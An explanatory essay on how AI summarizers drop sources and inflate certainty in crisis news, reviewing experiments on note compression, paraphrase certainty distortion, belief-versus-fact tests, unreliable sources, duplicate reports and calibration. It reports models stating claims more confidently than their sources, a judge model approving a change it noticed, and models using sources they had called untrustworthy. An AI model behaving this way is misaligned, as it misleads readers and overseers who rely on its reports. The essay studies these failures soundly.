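English grammar makes a source easy to remove. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) points out that speakers of many languages must mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English doesn't require this, so a writer short of space can cut "the ministry said" from "Forty people died, the ministry said" and still have a complete sentence.

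Kwon tested what happens when space is limited in the notes kept by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks and often compress what they have learned for later use. Kwon wrote 60 claims, each with a source and an indication of how certain it was, and mixed them with unrelated notes. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then shortened the whole set. A separate run of the same model, given only the shortened notes, judged whether each claim now appeared as established fact, with some qualification, or not at all.

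An early version of the test used a single short note and showed no loss, because the model had room to spare and even made the note longer. Losses appeared when the models had to fit eight notes into 25 or 12 words. The form of the note also affected the losses. One version put the source and the certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". The table gives Haiku's results at the 25-word limit.

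| What happened to the claim | Source in brackets | Source on a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with some qualification | 21% | 44% |
| Kept as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Dropped entirely | 52% | 45% |

The middle row is the worst outcome for a reader, because someone who reads the ministry's toll as fact may be misinformed rather than just unaware of it. Across both limits, the labelled lines raised the share of claims that kept a qualification by about 15 percentage points on each model. A second set of 60 claims, for which Kwon had published a prediction beforehand, gave nearly the same result on Haiku.

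Kwon's results are good evidence that a tight word limit can make a summary drop a claim's qualifications. They are also good evidence that the original wording affects whether those qualifications survive, since the claims and the surrounding notes were identical. They are weaker evidence about sources, because Kwon counted any surviving qualification as a success, even if the summary kept "unconfirmed" but lost the name of the source. Both models came from one company, and the claims were short notes rather than news stories. The limit of twelve words for eight notes was also far tighter than is normal for a chatbot. Apple's notification summaries, such as "Netanyahu arrested", are a closer match to that limit.

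Two of Kwon's other findings are discouraging for crisis news. Labelled lines did badly on claims whose sources disagreed, because a single "SOURCE" line had to hold both sources. Such claims are common on the first day of a war. In an earlier study of agents' notes, Kwon found that 55% of notes based on hearsay in conversations, which most needed qualification, lost the signs that the claim was uncertain, compared with 7% of notes based on business email.

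### From "may" to "is"

Models also change how certain a claim sounds when they have plenty of room. The most thorough measurement comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who studied what they call certainty distortion, a shift in expressed certainty between a text and a rewrite that should preserve its meaning. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the shift is

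*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive *δ* means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source (certainty inflation), and a negative *δ* means it sounds less certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which *δ* is not zero. The definition doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a model that turns "the vaccine may work" into "the vaccine works" has distorted the claim even if the vaccine does work.

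Nobody can measure *c* directly from a sentence, so the researchers estimated the shift by comparing texts in pairs. They showed a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without saying which was which, and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently. The model chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

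As a check on this method, 129 people compared pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance). GPT-5.4 mini's judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, so the model is a reasonable stand-in for the average reader. The disagreement among people also means that many of the shifts are small enough for careful readers to dispute.

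The researchers asked five models to rewrite 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers, either as a paraphrase or as a sentence for *The New York Times*. The models changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases and in 44% to 75% of the news versions. When models paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, they changed it in 12.5% to 38% of cases. One rewrite turned a finding that began "To the best of our knowledge" into "A notable breakthrough has been achieved".

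Human journalists also change the certainty of claims. The scientific findings came with real news sentences about the same results, and by the same measure 24% of those sentences differed in certainty from the paper. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have interviewed the scientists or read the rest of the paper, and nobody had told them to preserve the meaning of one sentence.

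Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, make a fairer comparison with people, but they study a related fault, which is broadening a result. For example, a summary might turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. They compared AI and expert-written summaries of the same 100 medical articles and found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the AI versions. Both studies suggest that models commit these faults more often than people, but neither tested journalists and models on the same news reports with the same instructions.

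The range of 44% to 75% includes slight shifts in certainty as well as clear ones, in both directions. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that GPT-5.4 mini rated as clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4% and 16%. Clear increases in certainty still outnumbered clear decreases for four of the five models.

### A source in the sentence, and more certainty

These experiments were about science and medicine, so applying their results to crisis news requires some caution. They also didn't measure attribution separately. Belem and colleagues list phrases like "according to" among the words that signal how certain a claim is, so a rewrite that dropped one might well have counted as more certain, but nobody knows how many of the shifts happened this way.

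Some rewrites added a source but also made the claim sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to use the style of science journalism, with openings like "Researchers have" or "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". The original sentence often needed no attribution because it appeared in the scientists' own paper. An evaluator who looked only for attribution would prefer the rewrite because it names a source, though a vague one. But "discovered", like "revealed", presents the finding as true. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the paper's own verbs and phrases like "We find", and shifted certainty less often.

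A summary of crisis news could change "the ministry said 40 people died" to "officials confirmed that 40 people died", so a test of attribution in these summaries has to examine the verb as well as the source's name.

Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, which fits Kwon's results, since hedges take up space. But length was only part of the cause. Even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models increased the certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of cases, replacing hedges with stronger wording.

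### Larger models and less randomness

Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with larger models from three companies, which helps show whether the problem disappears in more capable models. The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

| Model | Certainty changed | Rewrite more certain | Rewrite less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
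| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models distorted certainty less, mainly because they inflated it less. The larger Gemini model was only slightly better than the smaller one. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the smallest version, but it made claims less certain twice as often as it made them more certain. In a crisis summary, a claim made less certain would look like "at least 40 people may have been killed". The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

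Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion either. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should have reduced certainty inflation if random picks were the cause, but distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through more certain wording. The model often gave the highest probability to the stronger phrase.

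Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralization: broad conclusions were 76% less likely at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. They tested different models and measured how widely a conclusion applied, not how certain it sounded, so both results could be right. Neither study measured whether a summary keeps a ministry's name, so nobody can yet safely recommend a temperature setting for keeping it.

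### Repeated rewriting

News text often passes through more than one rewrite. A site may use AI to condense an agency's story, and an AI assistant may then summarize the site's version. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, then compared every version with the original.

Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but X-ray reports kept becoming more certain over later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", with each step small enough to look like a harmless change of wording.

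The X-ray reports may have drifted further because they started with 4.8 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, three times as many as the scientific findings. A story from the first hours of an attack is similar to the X-ray reports in this respect, since it is full of phrases like "said", "reportedly" and "could not verify". It would probably drift as steadily, but nobody has run the chain on news.

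A restored attribution can also disappear again. In a small trial with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore the qualifications it had dropped before the next round of compression. The model repaired eight notes, usually by adding a bracketed phrase such as "(per informal report)". None of the repairs changed the final verdict on a note, because the next compression removed the phrase.

Companies could try to catch such changes by having a second model compare each rewrite with its source. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows why this is unreliable. Kaliutau made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, also reworded the rest of each passage, and Kaliutau asked all four the same question about the reworded versions.

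| Model used as judge | Approved the change in the original passage | Approved it in a reworded passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 |

The altered sentence was identical in both versions. In one case, DeepSeek's response mentioned the change but dismissed it as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and approved the passage. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other ways, but that should have given the judges more reason to object. A checklist of things to look for greatly reduced the false approvals.

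Kaliutau's result gives reason to question every study that uses a model as its judge, including the one by Belem and colleagues. Their judge had an easier task, since they asked it specifically about confidence and mostly gave it single sentences. Their tests on whole documents are more open to doubt, because the judge first had to find each claim in a rewritten abstract or report and then compare the two versions, and the researchers did not validate this against human readers. In 500 academic abstracts, certainty shifted in 15% to 25% of the claims the judge could match, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In 800 X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences shifted. These whole-document figures are the least certain in the study, even though rewriting or summarizing a whole abstract is closer to what a news assistant does than paraphrasing one sentence.

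### Can models tell a claim from a fact?

A model might drop "the ministry said" because it doesn't properly distinguish what somebody believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduces a 13,000-question test of that distinction called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). A typical question states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true.

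Models often failed to acknowledge that a user believed something when the belief was false. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user says they believe people use only 10% of their brains and then asks what they believe, the model explains that this is a myth instead of answering the question. By the time the study appeared in a journal, the team had tested 24 models. The newer ones, from GPT-4o onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Zou said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, still had trouble.

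The result on other people's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that X", is more relevant to attribution because the wording is much closer to "the ministry said". Older models lost 15.5% of their accuracy when Mary's belief was false, but newer ones lost only 1.6%. So when asked directly, models from 2024 and 2025 can nearly always keep a third person's claim separate from the facts. Summarizing is a different task, because nobody asks the model whose claim it is. But the result makes confusion between claims and facts a less likely reason for dropped sources.

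In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) later examined why models fail on users' own beliefs. They tested ten models with public weights, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions, including "was told", "read online" and "seriously doubt". With "vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 points with "believe", while with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements.

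The researchers argue that when the models were asked whether the user believed something, they checked whether it was true instead. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the answers consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. That comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, so the researchers also told the models not to do it. Accuracy on false statements then rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions, which shows that the models were already able to do the task.

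Something similar could happen in a news summary. The model may just report how many people died, when it would help the reader more to report who says how many died. If it finds the toll in five articles, it may treat the number as settled and leave out the ministry that gave it. This is a hypothesis, because Nguyen and Salim used statements with clear answers and asked only about the user's own beliefs, whereas nobody can yet look up the true toll of an hour-old attack.

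Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked each model whether it supported each scientific finding and how strongly, then compared the answers with the shifts in certainty. The correlation was close to zero (about −0.1), so a model's opinion of a claim doesn't seem to be why it writes "is" for "may".

### Do models discount unreliable sources?

A model could also drop a source because it gives all its input documents much the same weight. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined this with documents about imaginary government agencies, crimes and disasters. Some imitated *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or *The New York Times*, and others imitated Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site or an unsigned conspiracy text. Each document came with a web address, and the models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.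 Because the subjects were imaginary, the models couldn't have known the answers already.

In the simplest task, a model was given a factual question and one unreliable document that answered it. The correct response was "I don't know." GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated figures from 4chan in 37% of cases and from fan fiction in 71%.

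The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In most such pairings, o3 gave the wrong answer less than 10% of the time. This suggests that the models can recognize a better source but will use a poor one if nothing else is available. This is a problem in the first minutes of a crisis, when a single post may be the only source. At 10:11, for example, no reliable report contradicted the Hammer Capital post about tariffs.

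The last task was to write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. Here the unreliable document got into the summary far more often.

| Unreliable document | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 60–79% | 57–67% | 61–87% |
| 4chan | 20–31% | 5–11% | 41–54% |
| Fan fiction | 30–46% | 7–25% | 49–56% |

In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source". It then drafted a sentence saying that the agency might run grant programs, and its final summary named one, the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the fan fiction. When asked separately, every model in the study could identify which sources were better than others, but the models didn't consistently act on this.

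The gap between what the models could identify and what they wrote resembles DeepSeek's approval of a change it had noticed. The gap doesn't directly show that summaries drop sources, because Ahdritz and Kleiman counted any use of the unreliable document as a failure, even an attributed one such as "according to a post on Reddit, the agency's budget is $9 billion." In breaking news, that might be the best available answer. They also tested models from 2025, gave them at most two relevant documents, and left outdated information, such as a death toll the ministry has since revised, to future research.

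### Does training reward confident answers?

A popular explanation is the way companies train chatbots. A model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Later, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Usually a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those preferences and scores the model's answers. If people prefer answers that sound confident, the chatbot will learn to give them.

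Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, cited by Belem and colleagues, that compared models at different stages of training as they answered questions. The models favored expressions that strengthen a claim only after they were trained on human preferences, and both the reward models and the human ratings penalized expressions of uncertainty.

This is weak evidence about attribution, however, because Zhou and colleagues studied how models express their own uncertainty when answering questions. A person who gives a low rating to "I'm not sure, but I think 40 people died" may accept "the health ministry said 40 people died", which sounds confident and well informed. Preference training also doesn't seem to push every model the same way. In the table of larger models above, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings more often than it raised it.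 A better test would give the same attributed sentences to one model before and after preference training and compare the rewrites. Belem and colleagues tested only models that had already had such later training, and they list preference training as a hypothesis.

They also suggest that models learn the habits of each kind of writing. Science journalists often leave out a paper's hedges, while radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt. A model that learned both habits would overstate certainty more in science news than in X-ray reports, as the five models did. Ahdritz and Kleiman point to an earlier cause, which is that models learn from documents without source labels and so have to learn the difference between a newspaper and a forum mostly from style.

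If summaries drop sources mainly because models imitate the writing they were trained on, summaries of crisis news could keep sources more often than summaries of science news. News agency reports attribute almost every disputed claim, and a model that imitated them closely would do the same. But models are also trained on many encyclopedia articles and histories that give the final toll of an old disaster in a single sentence with no source. When someone asks how many people died in an explosion that happened an hour ago, a model may answer in that style.

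## Is an attributed claim also a calibrated one?

People downstream who read "The governor's office said the dam has burst" learn who made the claim, but not how likely it is to be true. They need to know both to decide whether to leave. A summary that only attributes claims, however correctly, gives no probabilities, so it can't be well or badly calibrated. "The dam has probably burst" may be perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell who made the claim.

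### One report, a second source and ten copies

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what attribution leaves out. Suppose there has been fighting near a dam all night, and a woman downstream thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam has burst, which is her prior probability. Then the governor's office reports a burst. She thinks there is only a 60% chance that the office would report a burst if there had been one, since officials may not know yet or may want to avoid panic. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it would report one if the dam were intact, since officials make mistakes and sometimes lie.

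In 100 such nights, the dam would burst on 20, and the office would report 12 of those bursts. On the other 80 nights it would report 8 bursts that hadn't happened. Of its 20 reports, 12 would be true, or 60%. As a formula:

P(burst | report) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

Expressing the same result in odds makes it easier to add a second report. The first report is six times as likely if the dam has burst as if it has not (0.6 / 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of a burst by six, from 1:4 to 6:4. If engineers at a river gauge are equally reliable and independently report a burst, the odds rise by another factor of six, to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%.

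These figures depend on the source's record. If the governor's office falsely reported a burst on 40% of the nights when the dam held, its statement would raise the probability of a burst from 20% to only 27%. The attributed sentence would be identical in both cases, so naming the office helps most when readers know something about it.

If ten outlets repeat the governor's statement, the probability that it is true stays at 60%, because they would have repeated it either way. A reader who mistook them for ten independent sources would put the odds that it is true at about 15 million to one.

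Two reports are independent, in the sense this calculation needs, if their only link is the event. Once we know whether the dam has burst, one report must not make the other any more likely. Different owners or nationalities don't guarantee this. The British and Australian outlets that reported a Chinese cargo plane in Iran relied on the same misread flight data.

Some reports are partly independent, such as when a second reporter phones the same official and asks better questions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculated how much such reports are worth in an artificial setting where each report was right 65% of the time. When the errors of reports from one source were moderately correlated (0.3), a second agreeing report was worth 53% of an independent one, and a third 18%. If the second phone call to the governor's office were worth half an independent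 report, it would raise the probability that the dam had burst from 60% to 79%.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, tells reviewers to link all reports of one study but keep the useful information from each. An editor could likewise link ten stories about one press conference and keep the useful information from each.

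### The penalty for sounding too certain

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Asserting that the dam has burst amounts to stating 100%, which scores 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. If there is a 40% chance that the claim is false, the expected score is 0.40. Stating 60% instead has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

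Shao and colleagues give the general formula. If the evidence supports a probability *b* and somebody states *q*, the expected penalty is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)².

The first part is unavoidable because the evidence doesn't settle the question. The second part grows the further the stated probability is from what the evidence supports.

| What the reader ends up believing after one report | Probability | Expected penalty |
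|---|---|---|
| The dam has burst | 100% | 0.40 |
| Two independent sources agree (one is really a copy) | 90% | 0.33 |
| What the evidence supports | 60% | 0.24 |
| It could go either way | 50% | 0.25 |
| What she believed before the report | 20% | 0.40 |
| The dam has not burst | 0% | 0.60 |

A reader who ignores the report does exactly as badly as one who treats it as fact. A reader who gives it even odds of being true does almost as well as one who knows the exact probability, so in the first hour avoiding certainty matters far more than estimating the odds precisely.

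"The governor's office said the dam has burst" isn't in the table because it doesn't state a probability. Its penalty depends on how much the reader trusts the office. A reader who believes everything officials say gets the penalty in the first row, and one who dismisses everything they say gets the penalty in the fifth. Only a reader who knows roughly how reliable the office is gets close to 0.24.

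### Do models count copies as confirmation?

An assistant could do this calculation for its readers if it could recognize copies and weigh sources. Copies are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out many matching articles. Of the 150 matches they examined more closely, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

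They then made up claims about people who don't exist and asked four models whether the claims were true. Given one report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims. Given three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 71%. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had only the reports to go on. Their error was treating three copies of a report as much stronger evidence than one.

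Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different mistake. It accepted 64% of the false claims after one report, but none after three copies with a note that they were all reprints of one story. The note should have brought the rate back to about 64%, because each claim still had one source. Instead, the model rejected the true claims as well. If ten outlets turn out to have all relied on the governor, an assistant should likewise return to 60% rather than conclude that the dam is intact.

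Software can remove some copies before they reach a model. A program that compares wording recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that each of three AI models had reworded. If outlets use AI to rewrite agency stories, copies will become harder to tell from independent reporting.

Newer models can calculate how much weight to give reports when they have all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four of them nearly 3,000 puzzles with two sources, three reports from each, and an exact description of how reliable and dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted agreeing reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as nearly three independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku with copies but made Opus and Sol less accurate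 when the reports were independent. News articles don't come with such descriptions, so in a real crisis the harder task is finding out who got the information from whom.

A model can identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed 13 models two conflicting sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records had no effect on which claim it chose. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better record and always followed it. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models follow the most recent information more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Following the latest report often works for death tolls, which officials revise as they learn more, but a rumour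 isn't better than an earlier count just because it is newer.

Models also favor some kinds of sources over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that 13 open models generally favored governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Favoring governments is sensible for a birth date but risky when the government is fighting a war. The attribution may also be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing in the text authenticates the source. Hackers exploited the same weakness in people when they posted under AP's name in 2013.

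### Report, estimate or wait

When a claim is unconfirmed, an assistant can report it with only its source, add a judgment of how likely it is to be true, or withhold it until somebody confirms it.

The best argument for reporting only who said what is that an assistant can check the attribution. It can compare its summary word for word with a governor's statement about a dam, but it can't inspect the dam. Readers also start from different knowledge, and a retired engineer who lives nearby may know better than any model how far to trust the governor. If the assistant misjudges the claim, it also repeats the mistake to everyone who asks.

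This policy can produce false balance, where two claims get equal treatment although the evidence is lopsided. Suppose the army controls the dam and denies that it has burst. "The governor says the dam has burst; the army denies it" makes the two claims sound equally well supported. But if the army would deny a real burst nine times out of ten, and would always deny a false one, its denial multiplies the odds of a burst by 0.9, which lowers the probability only from 60% to 57%. An admission would be much stronger evidence. A summary that gives each side one clause leaves the reader to work out how much weight the army's statement deserves.

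Attribution can also become a cover for spreading falsehoods. Officials who know that outlets will repeat whatever they say can get a lie into thousands of headlines, each of which accurately reports what they said. An outlet that writes "the governor said" doesn't have to issue a correction if the claim is false, but readers who believed the governor are still misinformed. Editors at the *New York Times* made a similar criticism of their own Al-Ahli coverage.

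Adding a judgment of likelihood addresses both problems. It shows readers which of two accounts has better support, and it helps those who know nothing about the source. The judgment needn't be exact. After one report, any figure between 20% and 100% has a lower expected penalty than asserting that the dam has burst. American intelligence analysts already include judgments of likelihood in their work.

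The 0.6 and 0.1 in the example are invented, and real figures would be hard to get because few people keep a record of how often a governor's office reports floods that haven't happened. A peacetime record might not hold in a war. "60%" would also look like a measurement, and other people might quote the assistant's estimate as though it were another source. These problems are smaller if the assistant gives its reasons instead of a percentage. It could write, "The governor's office has no staff at the dam, and the river gauge downstream shows no rise." Reasons take up more space, and the assistant has to find the facts first, but readers can weigh them for themselves.

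Withholding a claim works best when the claim could do harm quickly and readers lose little by waiting. If summaries had left out the false tariff headline for half an hour, until the White House denied it, some investors would have avoided a loss. The same applies to the name of a suspect in an attack, since few readers need it immediately and a mistake could ruin someone's life.

In an emergency, however, withholding a report can also do harm. Suppose that the woman downstream would lose three times as much by staying home in a flood as by leaving. She should leave if the probability of a burst is above one third, so she stays at 20% and leaves at 60%. An assistant that withholds the governor's report keeps her at home, even though the report is more likely true than false.

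Waiting for a second source also blocks many true reports. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate chains of reports. It accepted half of the true claims, because the other half had only one original source. When the researchers raised the share of single-source truths to 80%, it accepted 22% of the true claims. It also accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through ten copies, because the software often failed to recognize at least one copy and counted it as a second source. When the copies were reworded, it accepted every false claim.

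For most crisis claims, it is probably best to name the source and give the reasons to trust or doubt it. Withholding a claim makes sense less often, when it would do serious harm if false and nobody needs it to stay safe.

### When to drop "officials say"

Attribution can make a claim sound too doubtful. Suppose drone footage now shows a gap in the dam and water has reached the town, so the probability that the dam has burst is 99%. Asserting that it has burst has an expected penalty of 0.01. If "officials say the dam has burst" leaves a reader at 60%, the expected penalty is 0.16. The attributed sentence is true, but people who know how newspapers work will assume that nobody could confirm the claim.

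An assistant should drop the attribution once independent evidence has settled the matter. One good sign is that people with the access and motive to deny a claim have stopped denying it. After Iranian state media announced Khamenei's death, "Khamenei is dead" was the right wording. "Israel says Khamenei is dead" would still have been true, but would have made an established fact look like one side's claim. This is a milder error than a chatbot denying a real event, but it can also lead readers to doubt something true.

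The decision to attribute applies to each claim separately. In Przewodów, it was soon clear that an explosion had killed two men, and a summary could say so without attribution. But any claim about who had fired the missile needed a source, because that was still in dispute. Attribution is also unnecessary when issuing an official statement makes it true. If a ministry with the power to close its airspace announces that it has done so, a summary can say "the ministry closed its airspace." Writing "the ministry said it had closed its airspace" would wrongly suggest that the closure was in doubt.

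A source can be worth keeping even when it is no longer needed to signal doubt. A final death toll may come from a court or a commission of inquiry, and readers may want to know which. "A commission of inquiry counted 156 dead" credits the commission without making the number sound like an allegation.

### Do hedges track a model's confidence?

An assistant that judges likelihood will usually express it in words such as "probably" or "appears to". Researchers test these words against two standards. *Factual calibration* compares them with how often the model is right. *Faithful calibration* compares them with the model's internal confidence, which researchers often estimate by asking the same question repeatedly. Nine matching answers out of ten would suggest about 90% confidence. A model that sounds sure and gives the same wrong answer every time is faithfully calibrated but still wrong.

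A model might use hedges in its own way and still be consistent. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was 80%, for example, readers could learn what the word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 question sets. They calculated a model's average internal confidence behind each hedge on part of one set, then used it to predict the model's confidence on other questions. The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on similar questions and by 12 to 29 on other question sets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26.

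Models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. Much of the apparent consistency in how they ranked hedges from weak to strong came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So readers can infer something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from its choice of "may have burst" over "appears to have burst".

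Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording reflect its internal confidence more faithfully. They also measured internal confidence in three ways, and the results differed widely. On a very hard exam, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 82%, 70% or 61%, depending on the method, and it got 11% of the answers right. This disagreement between methods is a reason for caution about all such studies, including Liu and Cohan's, which used only one of them.

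Readers are also unsure how much confidence a statement conveys. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI model seemed, and to give a lower and an upper limit. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. An assistant that translates "probably" word for word may therefore change how likely the event seems.

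Replacing hedges with percentages may not help. When Terranova and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities for each option were the best calibrated, followed by their hedges and then their stated percentages. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one version of the test and slightly overconfident in a version with buried evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the person who took the same test, so good calibration is possible.

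Training can improve faithful calibration. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for stating confidence that matched the consistency of their answers, and gave extra weight to answers where the model had judged this match correctly. A second model then turned the confidence scores into hedged wording. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts the wording after the model has answered, and notes that the result can only be as good as the confidence estimate it starts from.

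### Confidence in an answer and trust in a source

For crisis news, estimating a model's confidence from repeated answers may measure the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant finds one article, which reports the governor's statement that the dam has burst. The assistant can be almost certain that the governor's office said so, because the words are in its input, but the probability that the dam has burst is still 60%. If a researcher asks ten times whether the dam has burst, the model may answer "yes" every time because it reads the same article each time. The usual method would then put its internal confidence at 100%, and a perfectly faithful model, whose wording matches its internal confidence, would write "The dam has burst" without a hedge.

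To estimate the 60%, the model needs information on whether the governor's office has anyone at the dam, how often the office has been wrong, what it gains if people believe it, and whether anyone else has seen the breach. Measuring the consistency of the model's own answers doesn't provide this information.

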